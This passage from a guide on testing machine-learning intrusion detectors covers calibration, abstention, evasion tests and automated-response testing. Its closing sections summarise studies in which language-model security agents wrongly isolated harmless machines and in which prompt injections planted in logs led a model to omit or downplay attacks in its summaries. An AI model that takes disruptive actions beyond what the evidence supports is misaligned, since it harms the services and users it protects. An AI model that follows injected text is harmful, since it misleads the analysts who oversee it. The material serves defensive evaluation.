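A certificate applies only within its limits, so one that covers 2,000 bytes of padding provides no assurance against an attacker who triples the number of packets. It also proves only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct, so an attack the model scores as harmless can be certified too. The random copies take time to process and can blur the difference between attacks and ordinary traffic, which may increase false alarms or missed attacks. The team should therefore measure the false positive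 rate with the certified version running, and report what share of the test attacks were both detected and certified.

### Whether a test that every model can fail is any use

One objection to evasion testing is that a skilled attacker with enough time can probably get past any detector. If every product fails, the test cannot help a buyer choose between them, and requiring detectors to pass it before they can block traffic amounts to a ban on automatic blocking.

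This objection is a good one against a gate that requires zero evasions by an unlimited attacker, but much weaker against a gate that fixes the attacker's knowledge and number of tries. The models in Alatawi's study missed very different shares of the same altered attacks, and retraining made the classifiers in the PANTS study measurably harder to evade. A company could, for example, allow at most three successful campaigns out of 30, and some detectors might pass while others failed.

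A better argument for skipping the gate is that missing an altered attack doesn't cut off any legitimate user, so a blocker that an expert can evade still stops less capable attackers with no added harm. But blocking also shows attackers which attempts fail, so if a detector can be evaded after a few tries, they can keep changing the attack until it gets through. If the same model also decides what to escalate, an altered attack that scores low enough won't reach analysts either.

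Failing the evasion test should therefore limit how the company uses the detector, but doesn't always rule out blocking. The company might let the detector block only the attack families on which it passed, keep signatures and other controls in place, and send the remaining cases to analysts. If the company had planned to remove an older defence once the new detector could block, a failure is a good reason to keep the older one.

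Limiting the attacker creates the opposite risk, that a vendor or buyer chooses testers weak enough for the product to pass. The company should fix the number of tries, the time and the testers' access before the test begins, and publish them with the result. It should also record how many tries each success took. Two detectors might each miss three campaigns, but if one failed on the second try and the other only after 90, the one that lasted longer would give the company's other defences far more time to notice the attacker.

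## What a confidence score can and cannot decide

With a blocking threshold of 0.98, the detector on the invented network blocks an upload that scores 0.995 and sends one that scores 0.93 to an analyst. Whether these decisions are sensible depends on what the scores mean. Security products label at least four kinds of number "confidence", and a company can weigh only one of them directly against the harm a mistake would do.

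### Four kinds of number

A raw score is the model's output before anyone has compared it with outcomes. It may run from 0 to 1 without being a probability. If the model is good, events with higher scores are more often attacks, so a team can find a workable threshold by trying several on labelled data. But the team can't assume that 93 in 100 events with a raw score of 0.93 are attacks.

A calibrated probability does support that reading, but only for the mix of traffic on which the team checked it.

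A severity rating describes how much damage an event would do if it were real. Santillana's VX-One, for example, outputs four levels from benign to critical. It learned these from a table that assigns one level to each family of attacks, so a port scan is always "low", however certain the model is that it has found one. A product that blocked everything rated "critical" would be acting on the type of attack it suspected, regardless of how likely the attack was.

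A language model's stated confidence is generated text, but a team can also calculate a score from the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, does this with three language models trained to classify network flows. The method multiplies the probabilities of the word fragments in each label, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Longer labels have more fragments to multiply, so renaming "DoS" to "denial of service" could change the score for the same traffic. The team needs to check this score against outcomes too.

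### Reliability diagrams and temperature scaling

To check calibration, a team groups labelled events by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that were attacks. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. For a model that chooses among several labels, the team compares the model's confidence in the chosen label with how often that label is right.

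Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 test events, half of them attacks, one of four scores:

| Score | Events | Attacks | Observed share | Gap | Score after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of events in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.14. The model is overconfident because its scores are closer to 0 and 1 than the observed rates are.

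Temperature scaling is a common repair. It adjusts every score with a single number, T:

new odds = old odds^(1/T)

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of T = 2 reduces the odds to the square root of 19, about 4.4 to 1, which is a score of 0.81. The calibration error falls to about 0.01. A temperature below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

Some models are underconfident and need their scores raised. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a small published model that answers multiple-choice questions about office cases, including security incidents. Across 2,000 decisions, its average confidence was 55 percent, but 77 percent of its answers were correct. The published settings used temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98, which lowered the confidence of a model that was already underconfident. Fitting a temperature of 0.469 on half the cases cut the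 calibration error on the other half from 0.204 to 0.037. Calibration error doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, so a team also needs to check whether a detector is underconfident and sends too much to analysts, or is overconfident and blocks traffic that it shouldn't.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores in a two-class detector, so it can't make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless traffic. A model that gave every flow on the invented network a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, because one flow in 10,000 is an attack, but it would detect nothing. Santillana found that Kitsune, the detector that lost to a packet-counting rule in an earlier test, had a calibration error of only 0.037 on UNSW-NB15 but an area under the ROC curve of 0.61, not far above guessing. Two commercial models sold as returning calibrated probabilities,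 TypeSafe's Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1, scored 0.57 and 0.54. Nobody had trained either on this kind of traffic, so the results are a reason not to use them unadapted, but they don't show how well the models could do with training.

The overall calibration error is also too broad for a blocking decision. On the invented network, the detector may block about 889 of 10 million flows a day. If it scored all 889 at 0.99 and only half were attacks, those flows would add only about 0.00004 to the calibration error. The team therefore has to check the scores in the blocking range separately.

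### When blocking is worth the risk

Once a score is a probability, the company can compare it with the cost of each mistake. If an event has probability p of being an attack, blocking it costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false block, on average. Letting it pass costs p × the cost of a missed attack. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > cost of false block ÷ (cost of false block + cost of miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. If a false block is twenty times as bad as a miss, it is 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.95. A company could reasonably use the lower threshold for guest Wi-Fi and the higher one for its payment system. A threshold of 0.5, which Santillana kept as VX-One's default, gives the two mistakes equal weight.

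The formula leaves out the option of asking a person. Suppose a false block costs $200, a missed attack costs $2,000 and an analyst's review costs $20. If the company can only block an event or let it pass, it should block above 0.09. With an analyst available, review is cheaper than blocking when (1 − p) × 200 is more than 20, or p is below 0.90. It is cheaper than letting the event pass when p × 2,000 is more than 20, or p is above 0.01. The company should therefore block above 0.90, ten times the earlier threshold, escalate between 0.01 and 0.90, and let the rest pass. This assumes that the analyst decides correctly, answers before the damage is done and has time for every case.

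If the scores are calibrated, an event that scores exactly 0.90 has a 90 percent chance of being malicious. With a blocking threshold of 0.90, more than 90 percent of blocks will be correct, because most blocked events score higher than the threshold.

The formula also assigns a loss to each event separately, which is often unrealistic. A missed flow may belong to an intrusion that produces thousands of others, and catching any one of them might be enough. The formula's threshold is a good starting point, but it doesn't replace the limits on false blocks per day and per service.

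### Correcting for rare attacks

The probability in the formula has to be the probability on the live network. A test set with many more attacks gives a very different one. When only the share of attacks changes, the correction is:

live odds = test odds × (odds of an attack on the live network ÷ odds of an attack in the test set)

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on test data in which half the events are attacks. A score of 0.95 then means the odds of an attack are 19 to 1. On the invented network, the odds of an attack before scoring are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2 percent.

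Only about one in 527 flows with that score, or 0.2 percent, would be an attack. A company that correctly set its threshold at 0.95 but applied it to the uncorrected score would make about 526 false blocks for every correct one at that score. Even if a miss were ten times as bad as a false block, blocking would be justified only if at least 9 percent of those flows were attacks.

A score from a test set that is half attacks would have to be about 0.999995 to mean a 95 percent chance of an attack on the invented network. Checking that figure directly would take around 570,000 test events with that score, all of them attacks. Calibrating the detector on the company's own traffic, with its natural share of attacks, is much more practical.

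Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature. On the invented network, that score should fall to 0.0001.

The correction also assumes that attacks and harmless traffic each look the same as they did in the test. Santillana tried several methods that estimate the live share of attacks from a model's scores, using a period of CIC-IDS2017 in which 55.5 percent of flows were attacks. Every method gave an estimate of 4 percent or less. Most of those attacks were port scans, which were absent from the model's training data.

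### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

Abstention means that the model declines to decide, and the case goes to a person or another tool. Abstaining more often usually lowers the error rate among the cases the model does decide, but leaves more work for someone else. Nandakishore's results for the half of the data kept for testing show the trade:

| Share of decisions the model makes | Share of those that are correct |
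|---|---|
| 100% | 76.4% |
| 90% | 80.0% |
| 75% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 90.8% |
| 25% | 97.6% |

"Correct" here means matching labels another language model produced for synthetic cases, so the figures are better evidence about confidence thresholds than about skill at security work.

Choosing a threshold that meets a target error rate is harder. Nandakishore chose 0.70 as the lowest threshold with an error rate of at most 10 percent. The error rate was 9.2 percent on the data used to choose the threshold, but 14.0 percent on new data. Among security incidents, 26 of 177 accepted decisions were wrong, including one with a confidence of 1.0.

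The main cause was using the same 1,000 decisions to calibrate the model and to choose the threshold. The calibration method, a flexible curve, had partly fitted the quirks of those decisions. In a later analysis, calibrating with a single temperature and using a threshold of 0.75 gave an error rate of 10.0 percent on new data. Calibration therefore needs its own dataset, separate from the data used to train the model, choose the threshold or run the gate. When Nandakishore fitted temperatures on examples that were in a retrained model's training data, that model's calibration error on new cases was 0.087 instead of 0.024.

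Calibration also changes the share of cases a model decides at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the original Laya model would have decided 19 percent of cases, and the calibrated version decided 67 percent. If a vendor recalibrates a detector without changing the blocking threshold, the detector may start blocking far more traffic.

A model that abstains more often isn't always more accurate on the cases it still decides. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising a confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if decisions just below any cut-off are, on average, no more accurate than those above it. A team can look for violations by comparing accuracy across bands of confidence. The condition held in hospital records. The model chose the right care pathway for 35 percent of patients overall, but its accuracy was 93 percent for the 3 percent of patients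 it was most confident about.

Setting aside low-confidence predictions did not reliably reduce error on film ratings when Doku trained on earlier ratings and tested on later ones. Setting aside the least confident 10 percent reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but setting aside 25 percent raised it to 1.035. Confidence in that test depended on how many past ratings the model had, and a long history doesn't help once someone's taste has changed. Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings didn't help either. Disagreement among five separately trained models was a better signal, and using it to set aside 25 percent of predictions cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

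Doku used no security data, and most of the evidence about change over time comes from one set of film ratings. The mechanism could still plausibly apply to networks. A detector that has processed thousands of connections from a backup program may give them very high confidence scores, and may continue to do so after an attacker starts using the program to steal files.

Abstention studies in security often report results that are hard to translate into false blocks. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) describes a malware triage system that considers confidence, disagreement between models and signs of novelty. The system decided 93 percent of samples automatically and got 99.86 percent of those right. In two of the three datasets, however, 43 and 88 percent of samples were malware. If the system decided the same share of the invented network's flows with the same error rate, it would make about 12,700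 wrong decisions a day, and the overall error rate doesn't show how many of those would be false blocks.

*A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (Ali, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns its confidence threshold by trial and error. The system checks events below the threshold against a store of known attacks, then sends any still unresolved to a language model. The learned thresholds cut the number of cases sent to the language model by 59 percent, but the training penalised unnecessary escalation, so the drop partly reflects what the software was trained to do. The whole system's precision was 85 percent, below the 90 percent mark for blocking. A team testing a learned threshold should measure the errors among the cases the system no longer escalates.

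### VX-One on later days and new attacks

The most detailed recent test of confidence scores for network defence used VX-One, a small neural network that outputs the probability of an attack, its type and its severity. The medium version has 914,000 parameters and takes about a millisecond per event, fast enough to block traffic as it passes. Santillana fitted a separate temperature to each output and did the same for the competing models.

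The calibration errors below cover VX-One and the other models trained on labelled attacks. The by-day test used Friday's traffic to test models trained on earlier days.

| Test | Area under ROC curve, VX-One | Area under ROC curve, XGBoost | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, official split | 0.984 | 0.982 | At most 0.066 |
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | 1.000 | 1.000 | At most 0.001 |
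| CIC-IDS2017, split by day | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.39 to 0.45 |

Santillana summarises this as a rise in calibration error from 0.04 to 0.40. The lower figure appears to come from UNSW-NB15, so the comparison mixes two datasets. Within CIC-IDS2017 alone, the contrast is much greater, from almost no error to about 0.4. A team that checked calibration only on the random split would have missed this increase.

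VX-One ranked Friday's flooding attacks almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on the port scans that followed, with an area of 0.56. Santillana tried recalibrating with labels from the flooding period, but the calibration error on the port scans barely changed, from 0.553 to 0.552. Retraining on the flooding period raised the area to 0.80 after one pass through the data but left the calibration error at 0.554. A retrained detector can therefore catch more attacks even though its scores are still as poorly calibrated as before.

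In the tests on withheld attack families, Santillana also had VX-One abstain whenever its confidence in its chosen label was below a threshold. On UNSW-NB15, it abstained on 37.5 percent of the new attacks at a threshold of 0.5 and on 97.3 percent at 0.99. On CIC-IDS2017, it abstained on only 17.8 percent even at 0.99. The model labelled most of the new attacks as normal, and its median confidence for port scans was 1.000, so a threshold could not help because it cannot separate cases when nearly all of them have the same score.

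An explicit "unknown" label worked better where the model had examples to learn it from. VX-One's training data included 2.19 million program files of unknown family. When the wacatac malware family changed during the test period, the model recognised only 13 percent of the family's files but marked 85 percent as unknown. Santillana also retrained the network models with examples of each withheld family, teaching them not to favour any known label. Average abstention on the new family rose from 37.5 to 87.9 percent on UNSW-NB15. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero, though detection improved. In either case, someone has to discover and label the new attack first.

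Port scans appear only on Friday, so the by-day test can't separate the effect of time from the effect of a new attack. The test is still strong evidence that a model's good calibration on a random split can disappear, because every model trained on labelled attacks lost its calibration. The figure of 0.40 is a poor guide to results on other networks.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose a team has 99 labelled events that the model did not train on. For each event, the team subtracts the probability the model gave to the true label from 1, so a larger result means a worse prediction. For a 95 percent guarantee, it takes the 95th smallest of the 99 results, say 0.60. For each new event, the set then includes every label with a probability of at least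 0.40, which is 1 minus 0.60.

An event with an attack probability of 0.93 gets only the label "attack", while one with a probability of 0.55 gets both "attack" and "harmless". Li recommends sending an event to an analyst unless it gets exactly one label.

The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. But attackers and drift both violate its main assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new events together with the calibration events would make no statistical difference.

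The standard guarantee is also an average over all events, so a system could meet it, and score well on accuracy, while missing every attack. In Li's tests, coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) was close to 95 percent overall but only 48 to 60 percent for some rare attack types. Using a separate threshold for each type raised the lowest coverage to 94 percent or more on the two datasets concerned.

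The threshold that matters for blocking is the one set separately for harmless traffic. To guarantee that at most 1 in 112,000 harmless flows gets the single label "attack", the team needs to calibrate on at least 112,000 harmless flows that are all exchangeable with future traffic.

Li found that random changes to features an attacker could control cut coverage from a target of 95 percent to 39 percent on CIC-IDS-2018 and to 85 percent on HIKARI-2021. Calibrating on flows altered in the same way brought both back to about 95 percent. Most prediction sets on HIKARI-2021 still contained a single label, but those on CIC-IDS-2018 contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels. A set that large is almost never useful, even though it almost always includes the correct label.

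Calibrating on altered traffic also requires knowing how the attacker will alter it. When Li's attacker could query the model's score and choose changes accordingly, coverage again fell by up to 19 percentage points. Li's second remedy is to remove every feature that the attacker can control, along with any feature calculated from one. None of 180 attack attempts then changed the model's input, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. This protection depends on identifying every controllable feature. Li edited feature values and doesn't claim that anyone could send packets that produce them, so the attacks may overstate the danger from real traffic.

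Ordinary drift can have a much smaller effect. Against a coverage target of 90 percent on program files, Santillana measured between 89.5 and 93.5 percent in each of twelve later weeks. Coverage was 27 percent on a separate set of difficult malicious files, nearly all from unknown families. Weekly monitoring of ordinary files would not have revealed that weakness.

### "High confidence, therefore safe to automate"

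Nandakishore found that accepting the most confident decisions gave accuracy 6.5 percentage points higher than accepting the same number at random. This partly supports an argument vendors may make, that automatic action is safe because their product acts only when it is highly confident. But the argument also depends on several other claims, and some of them are weak.

The confidence score has to be a probability that holds for the buyer's own traffic. A vendor's score of 0.99 may be well calibrated across all its customers and still be wrong for a company with unusual software or few attacks. Whether the score holds for the buyer is the easiest claim to test, because analysts can investigate everything that scores in the blocking range and count how many were attacks.

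If two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement adds little support for a high confidence score, though vendors sometimes cite agreement as evidence. Santillana proves that good calibration of two separate scores does not usefully limit the error in their combination, so the team has to test the combined score itself.

The argument also assumes that the model's serious mistakes come with low confidence, so that abstention will catch them. VX-One classified port scans as normal with near-certainty, which is a clear counterexample, and an attacker can produce others on purpose. Suppose an attacker reshapes the 480-megabyte upload until its score falls from 0.995 to 0.02. The model is now 98 percent confident that the upload is harmless. A rule that sends every event scored between 0.20 and 0.80 to an analyst will miss it, because 0.02 is outside that range.

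Checking a random sample of low-scoring traffic is unlikely to find the attacks a detector misses. If the detector misses 100 attacks a day among about 10 million flows, a random sample of 1,000 has roughly a 1 percent chance of including one. Evasion tests and separate defences are much more likely to reveal them.

A high attack score is better evidence for blocking traffic than a low score is for letting it pass, because an attacker trying to hide has reason to lower the score and none to raise it. High scores are a reasonable basis for blocking if they have proved reliable on the company's own traffic, but a low score is a poor reason to skip other checks. The exception is an attacker who makes legitimate traffic look malicious to cause a false block.

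Finally, a correct verdict doesn't make the action safe. The cost formula assigns no cost to a correct block, but isolating an infected server still takes its services offline. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't account for that outage unless someone adds it.

### What the gate should check about the score

The team should run these checks on the exact combination of model, calibration and threshold that it will deploy. The pass marks are invented.

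| Check | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the blocking range are attacks | Analysts' labels for the company's own traffic, recorded after the calibration data | At most 1 mistake in 46 independent cases |
| Higher scores are more reliable | Share of attacks in each score range, from the same traffic plus a random sample of lower scores | No range clearly more reliable than the ranges above it |
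| Scores keep their meaning | The first check repeated for each later month | The same mark every month |
| New attacks don't look confidently harmless | Scores for each withheld attack family | At most half below the escalation threshold |
| Evasions don't look confidently harmless | Scores for every evasion that gets past the blocking threshold | At most a quarter below the escalation threshold |
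| Repeated questions give the same action | The same case put to a language model ten times, with small changes of wording | The same action every time in 95% of cases |

If the team finds one mistake in 46 cases, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of blocks are right. Here too, the team should count separate incidents, not flows.

The repetition check applies to any model whose answers vary between runs. When Santillana sent the same flows to Microsoft-Decision-1 five times, the model's top attack type changed for 13 percent of them. If a company relied on a single answer, some of its decisions would depend on which run that answer came from.

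The team should record the calibration settings with the threshold and treat a change to either as a change to the detector, even if the model stays the same. The team also needs a rule for events with no usable score, such as a flow with missing data or a language model's reply that contains no number. Sending these events to an analyst is safer than treating a missing score as zero.

If a product shows only a label, analysts can still run the first and third checks by counting how many of the resulting blocks were right. If the result falls short, escalation is the only safe setting until the vendor changes the product.

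## Testing the automated response itself

Even when the detector correctly identifies an attack, the command sent in response may target the wrong machine or cut off far more than the attacker. Tests of the detector's output can't reveal these errors, so the response needs its own tests.

### A correct detection that stops payments

Suppose malware infects a laptop on the invented network and begins contacting an attacker's server. The company uses network address translation, which lets many machines share one public address when they connect to the internet. Its payment service runs on a separate, uninfected server that shares the laptop's public address. The sensor sits outside the device that does the translation, so it records both machines' traffic under that address.

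The detector scores the laptop's connection at 0.995, and the response rule blocks the source address at the network's edge. The block stops the laptop from reaching the attacker, but it also cuts the payment service off from everyone outside the network. If the service handles 40 payments a minute, and staff take 12 minutes to notice the problem and three more to lift the block, 600 payments fail.

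This detection would count as a success in the tests of false positives, evasion and calibration, because those tests compare the detector's classification of each flow with the truth, and here the classification was correct. The detector never classified the blocked payment flows.

A quarantine can also isolate the wrong machine. Office networks usually lend addresses to computers for a limited time. If a laptop gives up its address at noon and another computer gets it at 12:05, a quarantine based on the morning's records isolates the second computer. Products can look up which machine held an address at a given moment, but only if their records are complete. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the defences of a very large company and called such identity records "single points of failure".

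Some responses destroy evidence. Powering off a computer erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of the malicious code, and reinstalling its software usually erases the disk too. Isolating an infected database server preserves the evidence but cuts off every application that depends on the database.

### Target, reach, time, load, reversal and failure

The team can test the response separately from the model by setting up a harmless server, adding a rule that scores any connection to it 0.995, and connecting to it from selected machines. The test needs no malware, and because the rule fixes the score, any mistake must come from the response. The team should start on a copy of the network. The pass marks below are invented.

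| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct target | Trigger a quarantine from 60 machines, including some with recently reassigned addresses | The right machine every time |
| Reach | Trigger each action while every important service runs test transactions | No service fails unless the team listed it beforehand |
| Time to act | Time each action from the first malicious packet until the traffic stops | 95% within 60 seconds |
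| Load | Repeat the tests with ten times the usual traffic and alerts | The same marks |
| Reversal | Have the staff on duty undo each action | Service works again within five minutes, with evidence intact |
| Model unavailable | Stop the model, slow it down and make it return errors | Traffic follows the chosen rule, and staff get an alert |

If 60 test quarantines all isolate the right machine, then with 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of quarantines would isolate the wrong one. This result applies only to the mix of machines tested, so a sample of desktop computers that never move would make the test too easy.

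With a test payment running every second, the reach test would have caught the payment failure almost immediately, because the block triggered by the laptop would have stopped those payments. A target test that checked only addresses might have missed the problem, because the malicious traffic really did come from the blocked address. To repair the rule, the company could match each alert with the translation device's log, which records the internal machine behind each connection, and then isolate only the laptop. The team would then have to repeat the target test, because a delayed log entry could point to the wrong machine.

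The result of the time test depends on when timing starts and ends. At QNET, isolation took 128 seconds from the first alerts. The workstation would send about 5 megabytes in that time at the speed of its 48-megabyte upload, in addition to any data it sent before the alerts.

To plan for load, Fallon and Shimeall suggest measuring a product's resource use in a trial and scaling it up to full size. This works well enough for storage but predicts delay poorly, because a queue can grow very quickly once alerts arrive faster than the system can process them. In Canale's tests, Google's Gemini 4 took 7.3 seconds to judge an alert, so it would need about four hours to clear a burst of 2,000 if it handled them one at a time.

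People who did not write the response rules should run the reversal test, using only the instructions they would have at night. They may find that the quarantine also cut off the channel they need to release the machine. If an action cannot be reversed, such as reinstalling a computer, the test should confirm that the system first saved a copy of the memory and disk.

If the model becomes unavailable, a device in the path of the traffic can fail open, which lets traffic pass unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. On the invented network, failing closed for five minutes would stop about 34,700 flows, of which three or four are malicious. But failing open could help an attacker who caused the failure, perhaps by flooding the model with work, and timed the real attack to follow it. A company could reasonably let office traffic pass under signature rules alone while stopping new connections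 to its most sensitive servers. The team should test a slow model as well as an unavailable one, because a model that takes ten seconds to answer can hold up traffic without triggering the fail-open or fail-closed rule.

### Blocks that an attacker provokes

An attacker can also manipulate an automatic blocker into cutting off the network it protects. Chung and Mok (2006) showed this in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, which studied systems that write their own signatures to stop new worms. In an "allergy attack", the attacker gets the system to write a signature that matches normal traffic, and the system then blocks the network's own users.

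In *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), Chung and Mok argued that checking each new signature against a stored sample of normal traffic fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They designed two attacks that the check could not stop. Their analysis and experiments with two signature generators indicated that the attacks would block between 10 and 100 percent of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

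Those systems are old, but getting a machine-learning blocker to block an address the company needs can be even simpler, because the attacker doesn't have to change what the model has learned. The attacker may only need to make attack traffic appear to come from that address. An attacker can forge the sender's address on some kinds of traffic, or send a real attack from a cloud service whose address many customers share.

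Defenders may not foresee how an attacker could exploit their automation. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a wargame about drones guarding a base. The defending team had not anticipated 11 of the 21 attacks that the other team devised. In one successful attack, decoys drew a drone off its route because it automatically investigated anything ambiguous. A single drone exercise can't show how often network defenders would fail to anticipate attacks, but it is a good reason to have people outside the design team plan the provocation tests.

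Protected addresses, rate limits and expiring blocks reduce the damage an automated response can do, but an attacker can exploit each of them, so the tests should try to exploit them too.

A protected list names addresses that the defence may not block automatically, such as the company's shared address and those of its payment processor and login servers. The team can test the list on an isolated copy of the network by sending simulated attack traffic that appears to come from each listed address. The defence should leave the address open and alert an analyst. An attacker who takes over a listed server would benefit from the same protection, so the defence should still be able to end individual connections from it.

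The rate limit must allow for normal blocking. The detector on the invented network may make 889 blocks a day, or about 37 an hour, so a limit of 100 an hour leaves some room for busy periods. If an attacker provokes 1,000 blocks in an hour, 100 take effect and 900 go to analysts. At fifteen minutes each, those cases would take analysts 225 hours, so the system should merge them into one case. An attacker might also use up the limit with decoys before starting the real attack. The test should include an attack that arrives after the limit has run out, and the company may want to reserve some blocks for its most serious cases.

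A block that expires after 30 minutes ends even if nobody notices it. However, an attacker who triggers it again every 30 minutes can keep the address blocked all day, and a test that triggers the block only once would miss this. The company could require a person's approval to block the same address again within 24 hours, which would limit the automatic outage to 30 minutes a day for each address.

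### Response agents trained in simulators

Researchers are also training agents to choose the response themselves through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a score. Letting an untrained agent experiment on a working network would be too risky, so most of this research uses simulators.

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, which run on a simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), an agent defends a small company network in the first two challenges, and several agents protect a network of drones in the third. In the fourth, a team of agents defends a larger company network.

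Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the fourth CAGE challenge in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. Agents lose points when simulated users lose work or can't reach services, and when the attacker completes damaging actions. They also lose a point each time they order a machine restored from a clean copy, though the challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty. It made up 41.4 percent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two agents that researchers use for comparison. The difference in how many restores the two agents ordered accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between their scores.

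Only 45.6 percent of KEEP's restores were correct by its own criterion, which the overall score doesn't show. Scores also vary by chance. Two identical agents differed by up to 14.9 points on the same scenarios, about three times the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. When Rice and colleagues made the attacker concentrate on damage, both agents lost about six times as many points. A CAGE score is poor evidence for letting an agent isolate or restore real machines. Rice and colleagues know of no response policy learned by reinforcement learning in production use.

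An agent may also do worse on a real network than in simulation. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says CybORG minimises this gap by offering the same actions in a simulator and on virtual machines. However, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend the network by disrupting normal traffic.

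A test in Sweden gives more direct evidence on transfer. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained two agents in simulation and ran them on a network of 37 virtual machines. In each episode, an automated attacker had two hours, and the defender could power off a machine or cut its traffic to other parts of the network. The team ran 134 episodes and compared the agents with a fixed rule, with doing nothing and with five people experienced in log analysis.

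The table shows average costs with simulated users on the network. The focused attacker took the fastest path to one machine, while the exploring attacker chose machines more randomly.

| Defender | Damage from focused attacker | Cost of the response | Total, focused attacker | Total, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
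| Agent trained without false alarms | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

All three automated defenders reduced the damage from the focused attacker, but their responses did much more harm than they prevented. Only the agent trained with false alarms did better than having no defender, and only against the exploring attacker. Adding simulated users raised that agent's total harm against the focused attacker from 3,214 to 5,812, mainly because ordinary activity set off false alerts.

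Training in simulation carried over to some extent, since the better agent beat the fixed rule on machines it had not trained on. The comparison with people is much weaker because only two or three people faced each attacker. The totals also depend on the value assigned to keeping each machine available, so another company could get a different ranking. A company testing a response agent should calculate the losses from doing nothing on its own network, and should not let the agent act if it can't reduce those losses.

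Both studies also show why response tests should check the network itself, not only the agent's log. CybORG discards commands sent to a busy agent without reporting an error. In the Swedish test, machines that the defender had disabled sometimes reappeared in alerts, which Nyberg and colleagues partly attribute to lost responses. They counted a defence as active from the moment the agent sent the command.

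### Language models that read the attacker's text

Attackers can plant prompt injections in the logs and alerts that a language-model agent reads, for example through the web addresses they request or the usernames they try.

The agent may also act wrongly without following hidden instructions. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let four models isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents, with 15 steps per incident to investigate, act and report, while another language model played an attacker trying to steal data.

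| Model | Runs with any containment | Runs with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of runs where the model acted | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often contained something harmless as well. Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated because it waited longer and had the fewest runs with a mistake. It had fewer such runs mostly because it acted less often, and when it did act, it made mistakes about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 did.

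The benchmark's overall score would be a poor pass criterion because it caps the penalty for wrong actions and doesn't penalize failure to contain the attack. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though nearly twice as many of its runs included a mistake. Barnes also measures "blast radius" as the number of wrong actions per correct one, which doesn't show how many services an action interrupts.

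Hostile text that fitted the incident influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25 percent of runs, while obvious commands did so in at most 7 percent. All the percentages are rough. The paper is inconsistent about whether it used 20 or 40 different scenarios. Every run included a real attack, and newer models have replaced all four of the models tested.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested hostile text more systematically in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, but they used gpt-4o-mini, a small older model that could only give advice. They combined four kinds of hostile text with four levels of defence and three tasks: labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. Each of the 48 combinations included 120 malicious entries. On average, the hostile text succeeded 26.6 percent of the time against the weakest defence and 11.8 percent against the strongest.

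Summaries were the most vulnerable. One kind of text made the model omit or play down the attack 96 percent of the time with the weakest defence and 38 percent with the defence that worked best overall. These summaries did not explicitly label the attack harmless, so a check for wrong labels would have missed the problem. An analyst who relies on such a summary to approve or reject a response isn't an independent safeguard.

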